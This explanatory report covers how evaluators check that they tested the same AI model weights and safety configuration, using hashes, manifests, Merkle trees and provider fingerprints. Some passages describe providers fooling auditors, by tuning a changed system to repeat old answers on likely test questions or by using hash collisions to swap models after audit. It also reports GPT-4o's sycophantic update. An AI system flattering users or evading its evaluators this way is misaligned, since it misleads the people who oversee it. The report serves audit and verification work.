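# Verifying that separate parties hold identical AI model weights and safety configurations

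## What would make two AI systems the same?

Model identity verification means checking that several organisations using the same name for an AI model really have the same model. The organisations may be developers, government institutes and private auditors that test models, regulators, or cloud firms that run other companies' models for customers. Most of the need comes from safety testing. If a developer, an institute and an auditor each test a model, pooling their results or applying them to the product on sale makes sense only if they all tested the same thing. Software engineers solved a simpler version of this problem long ago, and anyone can confirm that a downloaded program matches the one its maker released. AI models are harder to verify because their files are often secret and are only part of the system that answers users.

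Suppose two laboratories test a language model (a program that answers text with text) under the same name, and each sends it the same 200 dangerous requests. One laboratory reports that the model refused 59% of them, and the other reports 78.5%. The laboratories may have had different versions of the model, or the same version under different settings. They may also have run or scored the test differently, or the gap may be due to chance.

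Versions of a model differ in their weights, the numbers learned during training, of which there are often hundreds of billions. The weights and the architecture, the fixed plan for combining them, together determine what the model computes. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. One public name can refer to different checkpoints over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has used the name for several successive versions. Two laboratories that tested "deepseek-chat" some months apart could easily have tested different weights.

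The safety configuration is everything around the weights that affects safety. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words), the chat template (formatting that separates one speaker's text from another's), and classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) with their blocking thresholds. It also includes the tools the model may use, the sampling settings that control how random its word choices are, and the rules on who gets access. A different system prompt alone can account for the whole gap between 59% and 78.5%. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports both figures for a single checkpoint, before and after it was given a new system prompt, with no retraining. Refusals of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%.

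That side effect seems to be typical. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) covers 13 models and eight families of system prompt. It uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two things apart from how readily the judge gives one of the two answers. System prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well they told dangerous requests from safe ones. We should therefore expect two laboratories with the same weights and different system prompts to have different refusal rates, so a gap in those rates is weak evidence on its own that the weights differ.

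The same model can get different scores when testers use different methods. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta, on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the three shared code and transcripts, traced the discrepancy to how their programs extracted answers and to limits on answer length, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Safety tests are harder to score because someone has to judge whether a reply to a dangerous request was harmful, whereas mathematics problems have right answers. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between automated judges was only 0.356 on borderline replies to dangerous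 requests, compared with 0.990 when they judged refusals of harmless requests.

Safety results can vary by chance even when the model is unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of one safety benchmark on the same model, and the results varied enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on a lucky run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts gave highly unstable refusal decisions when only the random seed and the amount of randomness varied. Answers can differ even with randomness turned off. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of answers repeated exactly from run to run when the model always took its most probable next word. However, the verdicts on those answers changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Chance can therefore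 explain a gap of a few points, but probably not one of nearly twenty.

Laboratories can reduce the effects of chance by repeating a test, and of differences in method by swapping code, as the three institutes did. But both remedies work only if every run tests the same system. If a provider edits the system prompt between two runs, the laboratory will mistake the edit's effect for noise. If two laboratories run identical test code on different weights and get different results, they will look for a bug that doesn't exist. Until they rule out a difference in weights and settings, they can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the model, the tests, or an accidental comparison of two different systems.

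### What a served system adds to the files

Three institutes could each run Llama because Meta publishes the weights. Many other models stay on the developer's computers, and testers reach them as served systems through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a provider can make to a served system into layers. The model layer includes the weights and any quantised copies, whose numbers the provider has rounded to save memory. The system layer includes the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, the routing of requests between machines, and the amount of computation allowed per answer. At the surface layer, the same model may behave differently in a chatbot and through the API, or the provider may switch to another model halfway through a conversation.

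A refusal can come from any of these places. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, therefore counts blocked requests, which return an error or nothing at all, separately from replies in which the model declines in words. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a large portion of its test inputs to OpenAI's o3-mini came back as policy violations, apparently because a safeguard in the API stopped them before they reached the model. The paper scored these as safe and acknowledged that it had in effect assessed OpenAI's whole API rather than o3-mini. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's API refused far more biology questions than the others in the comparison, and attributes this to the access path rather than to the weights.

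The tested configuration can also be looser than the public one. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both temporarily relaxed their external safeguards, as Technology Magazine reported in *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* A customer using the same model names would have got a different configuration. An evaluation result therefore applies only to the exact weights and safety configuration tested, and verification needs to check both together.

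### Kinds of sameness

Two model files are byte-identical if every bit matches. This is the strictest form of sameness and the easiest to check, because it doesn't require running or understanding the model.

A slightly weaker form of sameness is having equal numbers in files whose bytes differ. A developer can save a model as one file or as thirty, add a line of description at the top, or store each 16-bit number in a 32-bit slot, which doubles the size without changing any value. All of these changes break byte identity, so a laboratory that compares only the bytes will wrongly conclude that the weights differ.

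Behavioural equivalence is the weakest kind of sameness, and it holds between two systems A and B on a stated set X of inputs. In its exact form, A and B give the same output for every x in X. Where outputs are random, A and B must have the same probability of giving each possible answer y to every x in X, so P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x). The exact form is too demanding for most purposes, because even a single model rarely produces the same text twice. X is part of the claim, so saying that two models behave the same means little without listing the inputs.

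Two AI systems can behave the same even when their weights differ. A harmless example is swapping two units in the middle of a neural network, along with all their connections, which rearranges the list of weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a deceptive case, in which a provider changes a system and then tunes it to give the old answers to the questions a tester is likely to ask. The new system matches the old one on those questions but can behave in any way on others. Conversely, two systems in the *PsychoSafe* experiment had byte-identical weights but very different refusal rates.

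Byte-identical weight files hold equal numbers, and equal numbers produce equivalent behaviour if the configuration and the details of the arithmetic also match. Neither inference works in reverse. Evaluators ultimately care about behaviour, but a behavioural comparison supports conclusions about the inputs in X and little beyond them. If the whole artefact matches, one laboratory can rely on another's findings even for inputs that neither would have thought to compare.

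### When a claim stays attached to a system

Names complicate this question because published results usually identify AI systems by name. Ristea and Mavroudis define a resolution as a mapping r: I → S ∪ {⊥} from a set of identifiers I (model names, version strings, file fingerprints) to a set of system configurations S, where ⊥ means that an identifier matches no configuration. They then fix a context C, such as a time period, a jurisdiction, a user group, or some combination. Referential stability holds for an identifier i over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c within C.

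Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, has both kinds of identifier. A branch name points to the latest work and moves as that work changes, while a commit hash always points to the same content because Git computes it from that content.

A safety claim about i is bound, for use in C, if i is stable over C and r(i) ≠ ⊥. (The second condition is needed because a name that resolves to nothing for everyone also counts as stable.) Any other claim is unbound, though it may well be true. "Model M refuses requests for help with weapons" combines the assertion that some configuration refused them in a test with the assertion that people who use the name M in context C reach that configuration. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days without the name ever changing. Someone who had tested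 GPT-4o the week before could have had an accurate result but no way of knowing which days' users it applied to.

Ristea and Mavroudis use the definitions for three purposes. The first is repeating an evaluation. If the identifier is stable, a failed replication means that the original result was wrong or the methods differed. Otherwise, the system may have changed. The second is keeping an audit valid over time. A regulator who certified a model in January wants to know in June whether the same system is still in service. Without a stable identifier, the regulator must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or assume the system hasn't changed. The third is comparing providers when one company hosts another's model. Customers want to rely on tests of the original, but the host may have quantised the model or removed its guardrails.

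*The name is not the model*, a self-published experiment from June 2026, suggests how large such differences might get. It compared replies to 100 harmful requests sent under one Gemini name through two routes. A panel of automated judges scored 57% of the replies as harmful on one route and 12% on the other. This was one person's test of one model name through one intermediary, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

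Ristea and Mavroudis treat a resolution as unstable when an identifier leads to "materially different" configurations, and they count hardware as part of a configuration. Whether a difference is material depends on the claim being checked. New processors that change an occasional word in a model's output don't matter to the claim that it refuses about 80% of dangerous requests, but they invalidate the claim that it gives one exact answer. The definitions allow for this, since S contains the configurations relevant to a given class of claims, but someone still has to decide which differences are material before anyone can check a model.

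### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Git's commit hashes are stable because Git computes them with a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any length and returns a short digest of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a weight file, however large, produces an unrelated digest. Two laboratories can each compute the digest of their own copy and compare the characters over the telephone.

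There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. Security depends on nobody being able to find such files. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. For an ideal 256-bit function, that would take about 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest. This is harder to achieve because a cheater can choose both files, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried. Finding a collision would take about 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible.

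The hash property that matters depends on who might cheat. An outsider who wants to replace a laboratory's published weights needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest as the original. A dishonest developer needs only a collision, which is any two files with the same digest, because the developer can prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one together, give the auditor the harmless one and deploy the other. Researchers have been able to produce collisions in MD5, an older hash function, since 2004, so an MD5 digest does not protect against a developer who supplied the file.

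A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a developer signs the statement "version 3 has the digest 9f2c…", every recipient can confirm that the holder of the developer's private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature doesn't show that the statement is true.

A commitment fixes hidden data now so that it can be checked later. It should be hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning its maker can't later produce different data that fits. A common construction publishes the digest of the data joined to a long random number. A developer could commit to a secret system prompt on the day of an audit and, months later, show the prompt and the random number to a regulator, who recomputes the digest and compares it with the published one. Without the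 random number, anyone could discover a secret that has few possible values. If the secret were a classifier threshold between 0.01 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01, they could compute the digests of all hundred candidates and see which one matched.

### Three separate questions

Parties that have the model files can compare digests to check whether their copies are identical. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on weights it ran locally instead of through the vendor's API, as TechRepublic reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The center could therefore know which files it had tested, but it could not conclude from this that DeepSeek's own service ran those files under the same settings.

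A provider can publish a correct digest of one set of model files and run another, and the customer sees only the answers. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers with public APIs and found that none published enough for an outsider to check that the system it served was the one described in its safety documents. Checking this requires evidence from the running system, which can be its answers, a statement signed by the hardware about what it loaded, or a mathematical proof about the computation.

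Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer may have a commercial motive to sell a different version from the one it submitted for audit, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing about the model, so that two evaluators could tell whether they had tested the same version. But the developer would presumably assign the identifiers, and could give two models the same one. A digest is better in this respect, because anyone who holds the file can recompute it.

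Many evaluators never have a copy of the model's weights. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the three published joint tests by the international network of safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and annotated data, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. An institute in that position has no weights to hash, so it must trust its partners to report correctly which model they tested.

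## What identifies a tested model in current practice?

Evaluators mostly cite a product name. NIST, the US standards agency, states in one evaluation plan that its public leaderboard will show each model "identified by name", next to the task and the score. The developer owns that name and decides which system it refers to. It can replace the system at any time, and customers will only know if they notice a change in the answers.

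Dated snapshots are more precise. A customer who asks OpenAI's API for "gpt-4o" lets OpenAI choose the version, whereas "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should always mean the version of that date. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the documentation presents such snapshots as immutable, and researchers and auditors widely treat them that way. But an outsider can't recompute the date from anything, so they have to trust the provider to keep the snapshot stable. The provider's assurance may also cover less than a tester assumes, because a company could keep a snapshot's weights fixed and still change the classifier in front of them or the software that runs them without changing the date.

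Developers of open models usually publish them in repositories on Hugging Face, a hosting site built on Git. A tester who downloads a model by name alone normally gets the version the main branch points to that day. A laboratory that downloads a model in March may therefore hold different files from one that downloads it in May. Often the only change is a corrected chat template, but the template is part of the safety configuration, and the owner can also replace the weights.

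Git also has tags, which are labels such as "v1.0" that the owner attaches to one commit. Owners are meant to leave tags unchanged, but Git allows them to move or delete a tag. Only the commit hash is stable by design, though the owner can still delete the repository, and then nobody can download the files that the hash identifies.

System cards, the documents in which developers report safety results at a model's release, describe a model at one moment. Some tests in them may come from an earlier checkpoint than the one on sale, and if a card says only "an early version", nobody but the developer can look up which file that was. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that details of how the results in system cards were produced can be scant. A developer would find it hard to rewrite a system card unnoticed, because anyone can save a copy, but the served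 system can still come to differ from the one the card describes.

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

With each answer, OpenAI's API can return a short code called system_fingerprint, which is a finer identifier than a snapshot date. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. If the code were a stable reference, one tester could record it and a later tester could check for it.

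Ristea and Mavroudis tried this between 11 March and 10 May 2026, collecting 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names, or 69,600 in total. They used the same prompt throughout and sent it 100 times per measurement, with the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero and a fixed seed. All requests came from one American account at one internet address, so any variation must have come from OpenAI's side.

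| Requested name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

A stable reference would give one value per row, or perhaps a few values that changed on clear dates. Two gpt-4.1 requests picked at random from the two months have at most a 7.2% chance of sharing a fingerprint, because that chance can't exceed the share of the most common value. For the steadiest snapshot, the limit is 18.8%. A laboratory that recorded the fingerprint during a test would therefore learn almost nothing from finding a different one later.

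The field depends on the whole serving setup, so these results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights 223 times. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the field. A large provider runs the same model on many groups of machines, possibly with different software on each. The values rotated as well as drifting over time, as we would expect if requests kept reaching different groups. The weights behind "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" may have stayed the same throughout, but we can't tell from the survey, and a customer who relied on the field couldn't tell either.

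A fingerprint could give a tester a fair idea of which snapshot had answered, though it couldn't show that the snapshot was unchanged. The undated name "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's set. This fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that snapshot at the time. The May and November snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface, the Responses API.

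*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found that answers with the same fingerprint were no more alike than answers with different ones. Its tests of OpenAI's API produced 19 fingerprints in one day, and pairs of answers with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less (0.854) than pairs with different ones (0.884). Mistral and Qwen left the fingerprint field empty. In a separate replay of 100 identical requests, the fingerprint was blank and every label the provider returned was the same both times, but 22 of the requests produced a different ranking. An auditor who compared only the labels would have missed those differences.

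### One name, several systems

GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of one model name covering several systems, because OpenAI published a timeline. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first gave the new, sycophantic version to a small number of users as an experiment. It began the general rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

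"GPT-4o" in ChatGPT thus referred to at least three configurations within a week: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a revised system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using "GPT-4o" at the same moment could be talking to different models. A safety tester who ran half a test on Saturday and the other half on Monday would have combined results from different configurations, and the resulting refusal rate would not have described any one of them.

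Updates like the one in April were not unusual. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. The company didn't announce the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it has since promised to announce subtle changes too. These updates were to ChatGPT, so researchers who used dated snapshots through the API may have been unaffected. That is a good reason to cite snapshots, despite their weaknesses, but most of the public uses the chatbot.

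Pre-release models pose a different version of the problem, because the developer may still be training them while outsiders test them. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

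With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance. If two checkpoints both had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. But a reader who saw both scores under the name "Mythos Preview" would have had no reason to consider that the model had improved, and would probably have attributed the gap to luck or a change in the test.

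UK AISI said that the checkpoint was newer, but others were less careful about such differences, or their readers missed them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a public dispute to different checkpoints sharing a name. Some benchmark results came from an "early" internal checkpoint whose hacking ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release, received the much stronger "April" version. People who called the model overrated and people who called it a leap could both cite sound measurements because they were describing different weights.

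Even an accurate identifier can fail to make clear that the tested model differs from the released one. In April 2025 Meta entered a model in LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports. Its full label was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", while the model that the public could download was Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had tuned the experimental version to please human voters. Its answers in the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena released were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena later ranked the unmodified model, it ranked below rivals that were already months old, as Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* notes.

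According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta broke no explicit rule and used the correct label, but readers had no indication that the scores did not belong to the freely available model. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its policies. The word "Experimental" did distinguish the two models, but people shorten long labels to the part they recognise. A distinct identifier helps only if readers can compare it with the released product's identifier.

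### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The international network of safety institutes has had to deal with this question because its members run tests together. In its 2024 pilot, three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, and their mathematics scores differed because of their own software. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the United States' run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. These scores differed because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones.

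The Singapore AI Safety Institute also lists model version, quantisation and hosting as choices that may affect results. An open model's name doesn't specify all of these. Meta, for example, released Llama-3.1 405B at more than one level of numerical precision. If the mathematics scores had still differed after the debugging, the institutes would have needed to establish whether they were running the same files, which they couldn't have done from the model's name alone.

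Later exercises partly avoided the problem by having one institute run the model for everyone. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. For the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the transcripts in their own languages. Because only one institute was running the model, nobody had to check whether two institutes had the same one, but eight other participants had to rely on Singapore to say what it had run.

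In the cybersecurity part, by contrast, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia each ran two open models themselves. They agreed on a baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and access to the same two programming tools. Each team then changed one setting at a time and held the rest constant. For example, when they tested different prompts at a temperature of 1.0, they also reran the baseline at 1.0.

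Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on its success rate. Higher temperatures reduced the success of Model E but not Model F. Seah and colleagues think that two other sampling settings explain this. Model F's sampling was limited to its 64 most probable tokens, and among those to the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits, so a high temperature made it more likely to produce improbable tokens. Laboratories that agree on "temperature 1.0" but leave the other settings at each model's defaults may therefore still test models under different sampling limits.

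The teams could coordinate in this detail because they knew which models they were running. The published account identifies each model only by a letter, so nobody outside the network can repeat the tests or apply the findings to a product. There may be good diplomatic reasons for withholding the names, as the exercise was about methods and the institutes did not want to rank companies.

In *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks other evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the sampling settings, and whether safeguards were on or off. It warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It also asks for the commit hash of the evaluation code, which lets an evaluator prove which test was run. For the model itself,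 it asks only for a version and not for a digest of the weights, even where the evaluator has downloaded them, so an evaluator who records only what the guidance requests cannot prove which model was tested.

The guidance suggests one check on the model: evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This should catch a broken chat template or a badly quantised copy. It is unlikely to catch a modest change in refusals, partly because the guidance covers capability tests and not safeguard tests. The developer's scores may also come from a different checkpoint, as some of those for Mythos Preview did, in which case an evaluator with the right model would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

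### What laws and voluntary codes require

Regulators have focused on when a developer must test or report, and much less on how to identify the tested model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include details such as the release date and intended uses, but it does not have to include a digest. Large developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, which leaves the decision with them.

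The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. The code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. The chapter also expects developers to update their safety reports when a change undermines the case they made for the model, for instance when further training or new tools alter what it can do. The code's documentation form has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, if available. The form gives as examples a secure hash for a model distributed as files and the web address for a model offered as a service.

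That second example is weak because a service's address is another name the provider controls, and the provider can change the model it leads to. The European form suggests a digest for models whose files outsiders can already hash, but an address for models whose files outsiders can't see, which include the most heavily used ones.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the AI Act and similar laws assume that an audit stays informative until the provider declares a change. This works only if the provider recognises which changes matter. OpenAI ran its usual tests on an April 2025 update, thought the update subtle and did not announce it, apparently in good faith. A rule that relied on OpenAI's judgement of what was substantial might well have missed the update until users complained.

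NPR reports that in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An external auditor can't tell any better than anyone else whether customers later receive the system it examined. It could ask for a digest as a condition of the work, but outside evaluators have little bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release instead of the agreed five. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that 20 are often necessary. Evaluators will probably not get a digest just by asking, so a regulator or the companies themselves would have to require it.

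### A hash as part of the model's name

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed that companies adopt such a requirement. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) compares AI models with proprietary operating systems, whose makers also keep control of the product. Each component of an operating system has a hash, and the list of hashes identifies the whole build, but AI models have no such build identity.

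Tang's first step is to publish an identity hash in the model ID of each deployed snapshot. Anyone with access to the snapshot should also be able to replay its answers, using software that always gives the same output for the same input. The second step is to run the system card's tests on hardware that records the complete transcripts and signs a statement of what it ran. Third, the developer would deposit an exact copy of the system with someone else and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken it on every risk. Outsiders could then recompute the hash and check the old transcripts.

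The later steps exist because a provider could still publish the hash of one system and run another. Until the developer releases the files, only the developer and whoever holds the deposited copy can recompute the hash.

Publishing the hash would still be worthwhile. Two laboratories could compare the hashes they had received to learn whether the provider claimed to be serving them the same thing, which they could not have learned from the name "GPT-4o" in April 2025. At present, a provider can switch models under an unchanged name without saying anything false. If it switched models but kept publishing the old hash, it would be making a specific false statement that a former employee, a court or the eventual release of the files could expose.

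A hash of only the weights would not have changed when OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night, so testers would have wrongly concluded that nothing had happened. A hash of every detail of the serving setup could change as often as OpenAI's fingerprints did, and testers would soon learn to ignore it. A single hash has to cover something in between, whereas separate hashes for the weights, the safety configuration and the serving software would let a tester see which of them had changed.

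## How do two parties check that they hold the same weights?

Two laboratories that both have the files can check the hash of the weights more easily than any of the other hashes a provider could publish. But a large model is a folder of files, which may include forty weight files, a configuration file that describes the architecture, a tokenizer (the table for cutting text into tokens) and various text files. The laboratories need a procedure that reduces the whole folder to one digest and gives the same digest whenever the contents match.

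The two parties first have to agree on which files to compare. A laboratory that downloads a model with Git also gets a hidden folder of version history, which will differ from its partner's even when the weights are identical. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) deletes that folder before hashing a model. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free tool from an open-source project for signing software, skips Git's files by default.

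Each laboratory then hashes every file on the list and writes a manifest, a short text that lists each file's path and digest on its own line. Changing the order of the lines or the spacing would change the manifest's hash, so the laboratories also agree on a fixed order and spacing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls this putting the manifest in canonical form. Hashing the finished manifest gives a single digest for the whole model.

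For a small model, the laboratories could instead join all the files end to end and hash the result. CoSAI recommends hashing the files separately for larger models, partly because a computer can then hash several at once. Users can also check only the files they need, which helps when a repository holds the same model in several formats. If the final digests differ, the laboratories can compare the two manifests to find which file differs.

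A manifest specifies which files belong together. Signing each file without one would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could then mix signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, someone could combine the weights from March with the tokenizer from May, and every signature would still be valid.

Finally, the laboratories compare digests over an authenticated channel, where each knows who is at the other end and nobody can alter the messages. An attacker who can replace a laboratory's files may also be able to edit the email that contains the expected digest. A signed message or a call to a known phone number makes that harder. Each laboratory must also compute the digest from its own copy of the weights, because digests copied from the same web page will match even if the laboratories' weights differ.

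### Merkle trees

Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB, according to Red Hat. If one such file differs from its counterpart, the manifest identifies the file but not which part of it differs. A Merkle tree locates the difference much more precisely. To build one, a party cuts the data into small pieces and hashes each piece. The resulting digests are the leaves of the tree. The party then hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, which halves their number, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains.

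A model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights), stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, takes up 800 GB. Splitting the weights into pieces of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) gives about 763,000 leaves. A binary tree 19 levels deep can hold only 524,288 leaves, while one 20 levels deep can hold 1,048,576, so this tree is 20 levels deep.

Someone who knows only the root can check any single piece. The sender supplies the piece and the digest of its neighbour at each of the 20 levels. The recipient hashes the piece, joins the result to the first neighbour's digest, hashes again, and repeats this for each level. The final result should equal the root. With 32-byte digests, this proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, regardless of how the other 800 GB are stored. The sender would have to find a collision in the hash function to pass off a false piece.

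Two laboratories whose roots differ can use the tree to find where their copies diverge. They exchange the two digests just below the root, follow whichever one doesn't match, and repeat one level down. If a single piece differs, they find it after 20 steps, and each has sent 40 digests, or 1,280 bytes. If thousands of pieces differ, the search keeps branching, and exchanging all the leaves, about 24 MB, is simpler.

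Which pieces differ often suggests the cause. If only one piece differs, the cause is probably a damaged disk or a faulty download, although someone could have edited a few weights on purpose. If only a few layers differ, someone may have retrained those layers and frozen the rest. If nearly every piece differs, the laboratories probably have different checkpoints, or the same weights stored in a different layout.

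The laboratories must agree on the hash function and on how to build the tree. For the same data, a tree with 1 MiB pieces has a different root from one with 8 KiB pieces, and neither root equals the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest. The laboratories also need a rule for the digest left over when a level has an odd number of them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs), adds a padding digest.

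### How long hashing takes

Ordinary hash functions are slow on files this large because they are iterated. SHA-256 splits its input into blocks m₁, m₂, … and updates a short internal state with each block: sᵢ = h(sᵢ₋₁, mᵢ). The digest is the last state. Each step needs the previous result, so a computer can't divide the work among many processors.

Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, an old 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 800 GB would take about 40 minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate several minutes for 100 GB, which implies a similar time for 800 GB. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB each, which would mean only five to ten minutes for 800 GB.

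Trees are faster because processors can hash the pieces independently. Gan and Ghodsi made hashing up to 269 times faster by moving it to a GPU. Sigstore reports signing a 14 GB model in 2.1 seconds. At that speed, 800 GB would take two minutes if the disks could deliver the data fast enough. BLAKE3, a newer hash function with a built-in tree, has a program that its developers say is ten times faster than the usual SHA-256 program on a typical desktop.

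Even 40 minutes is little time for a laboratory that will spend days testing the model. Hashing is more of a burden for a company that checks thousands of variants, or that wants to check a model every time it starts. Trees also reduce this work, because after a change to one piece, the company needs to recompute only that piece's digest and the 20 above it.

### When the files differ but the numbers don't

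A mismatch doesn't always mean that the weights differ, because the way weights are stored allows files with different bytes to hold the same numbers. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), many leading models now come in the safetensors format. A safetensors file begins with a text header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). The numbers follow the header.

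Several harmless changes will therefore alter the digest:

- Re-sharding, which divides the same tensors among a different number of files, changes nearly every file.
- Renaming a tensor changes the header and leaves the numbers alone. Developers do this when two programs expect different names for the same layer.
- Adding a description also changes only the header. But if the header gets longer, all the numbers move along, so in a Merkle tree over the whole file almost every leaf changes.
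- Converting the model to another format, such as GGUF, which is popular for running models on personal computers, rearranges the whole file even if every number survives.

Laboratories can avoid these false alarms by hashing the tensors instead of the files. For each tensor, a laboratory computes a digest of the tensor's agreed name, number type, shape and values in a fixed order. It then sorts the tensors by name and hashes the list of their digests. File boundaries and descriptions no longer affect the result, and a translation table can map each program's tensor names to the agreed ones.

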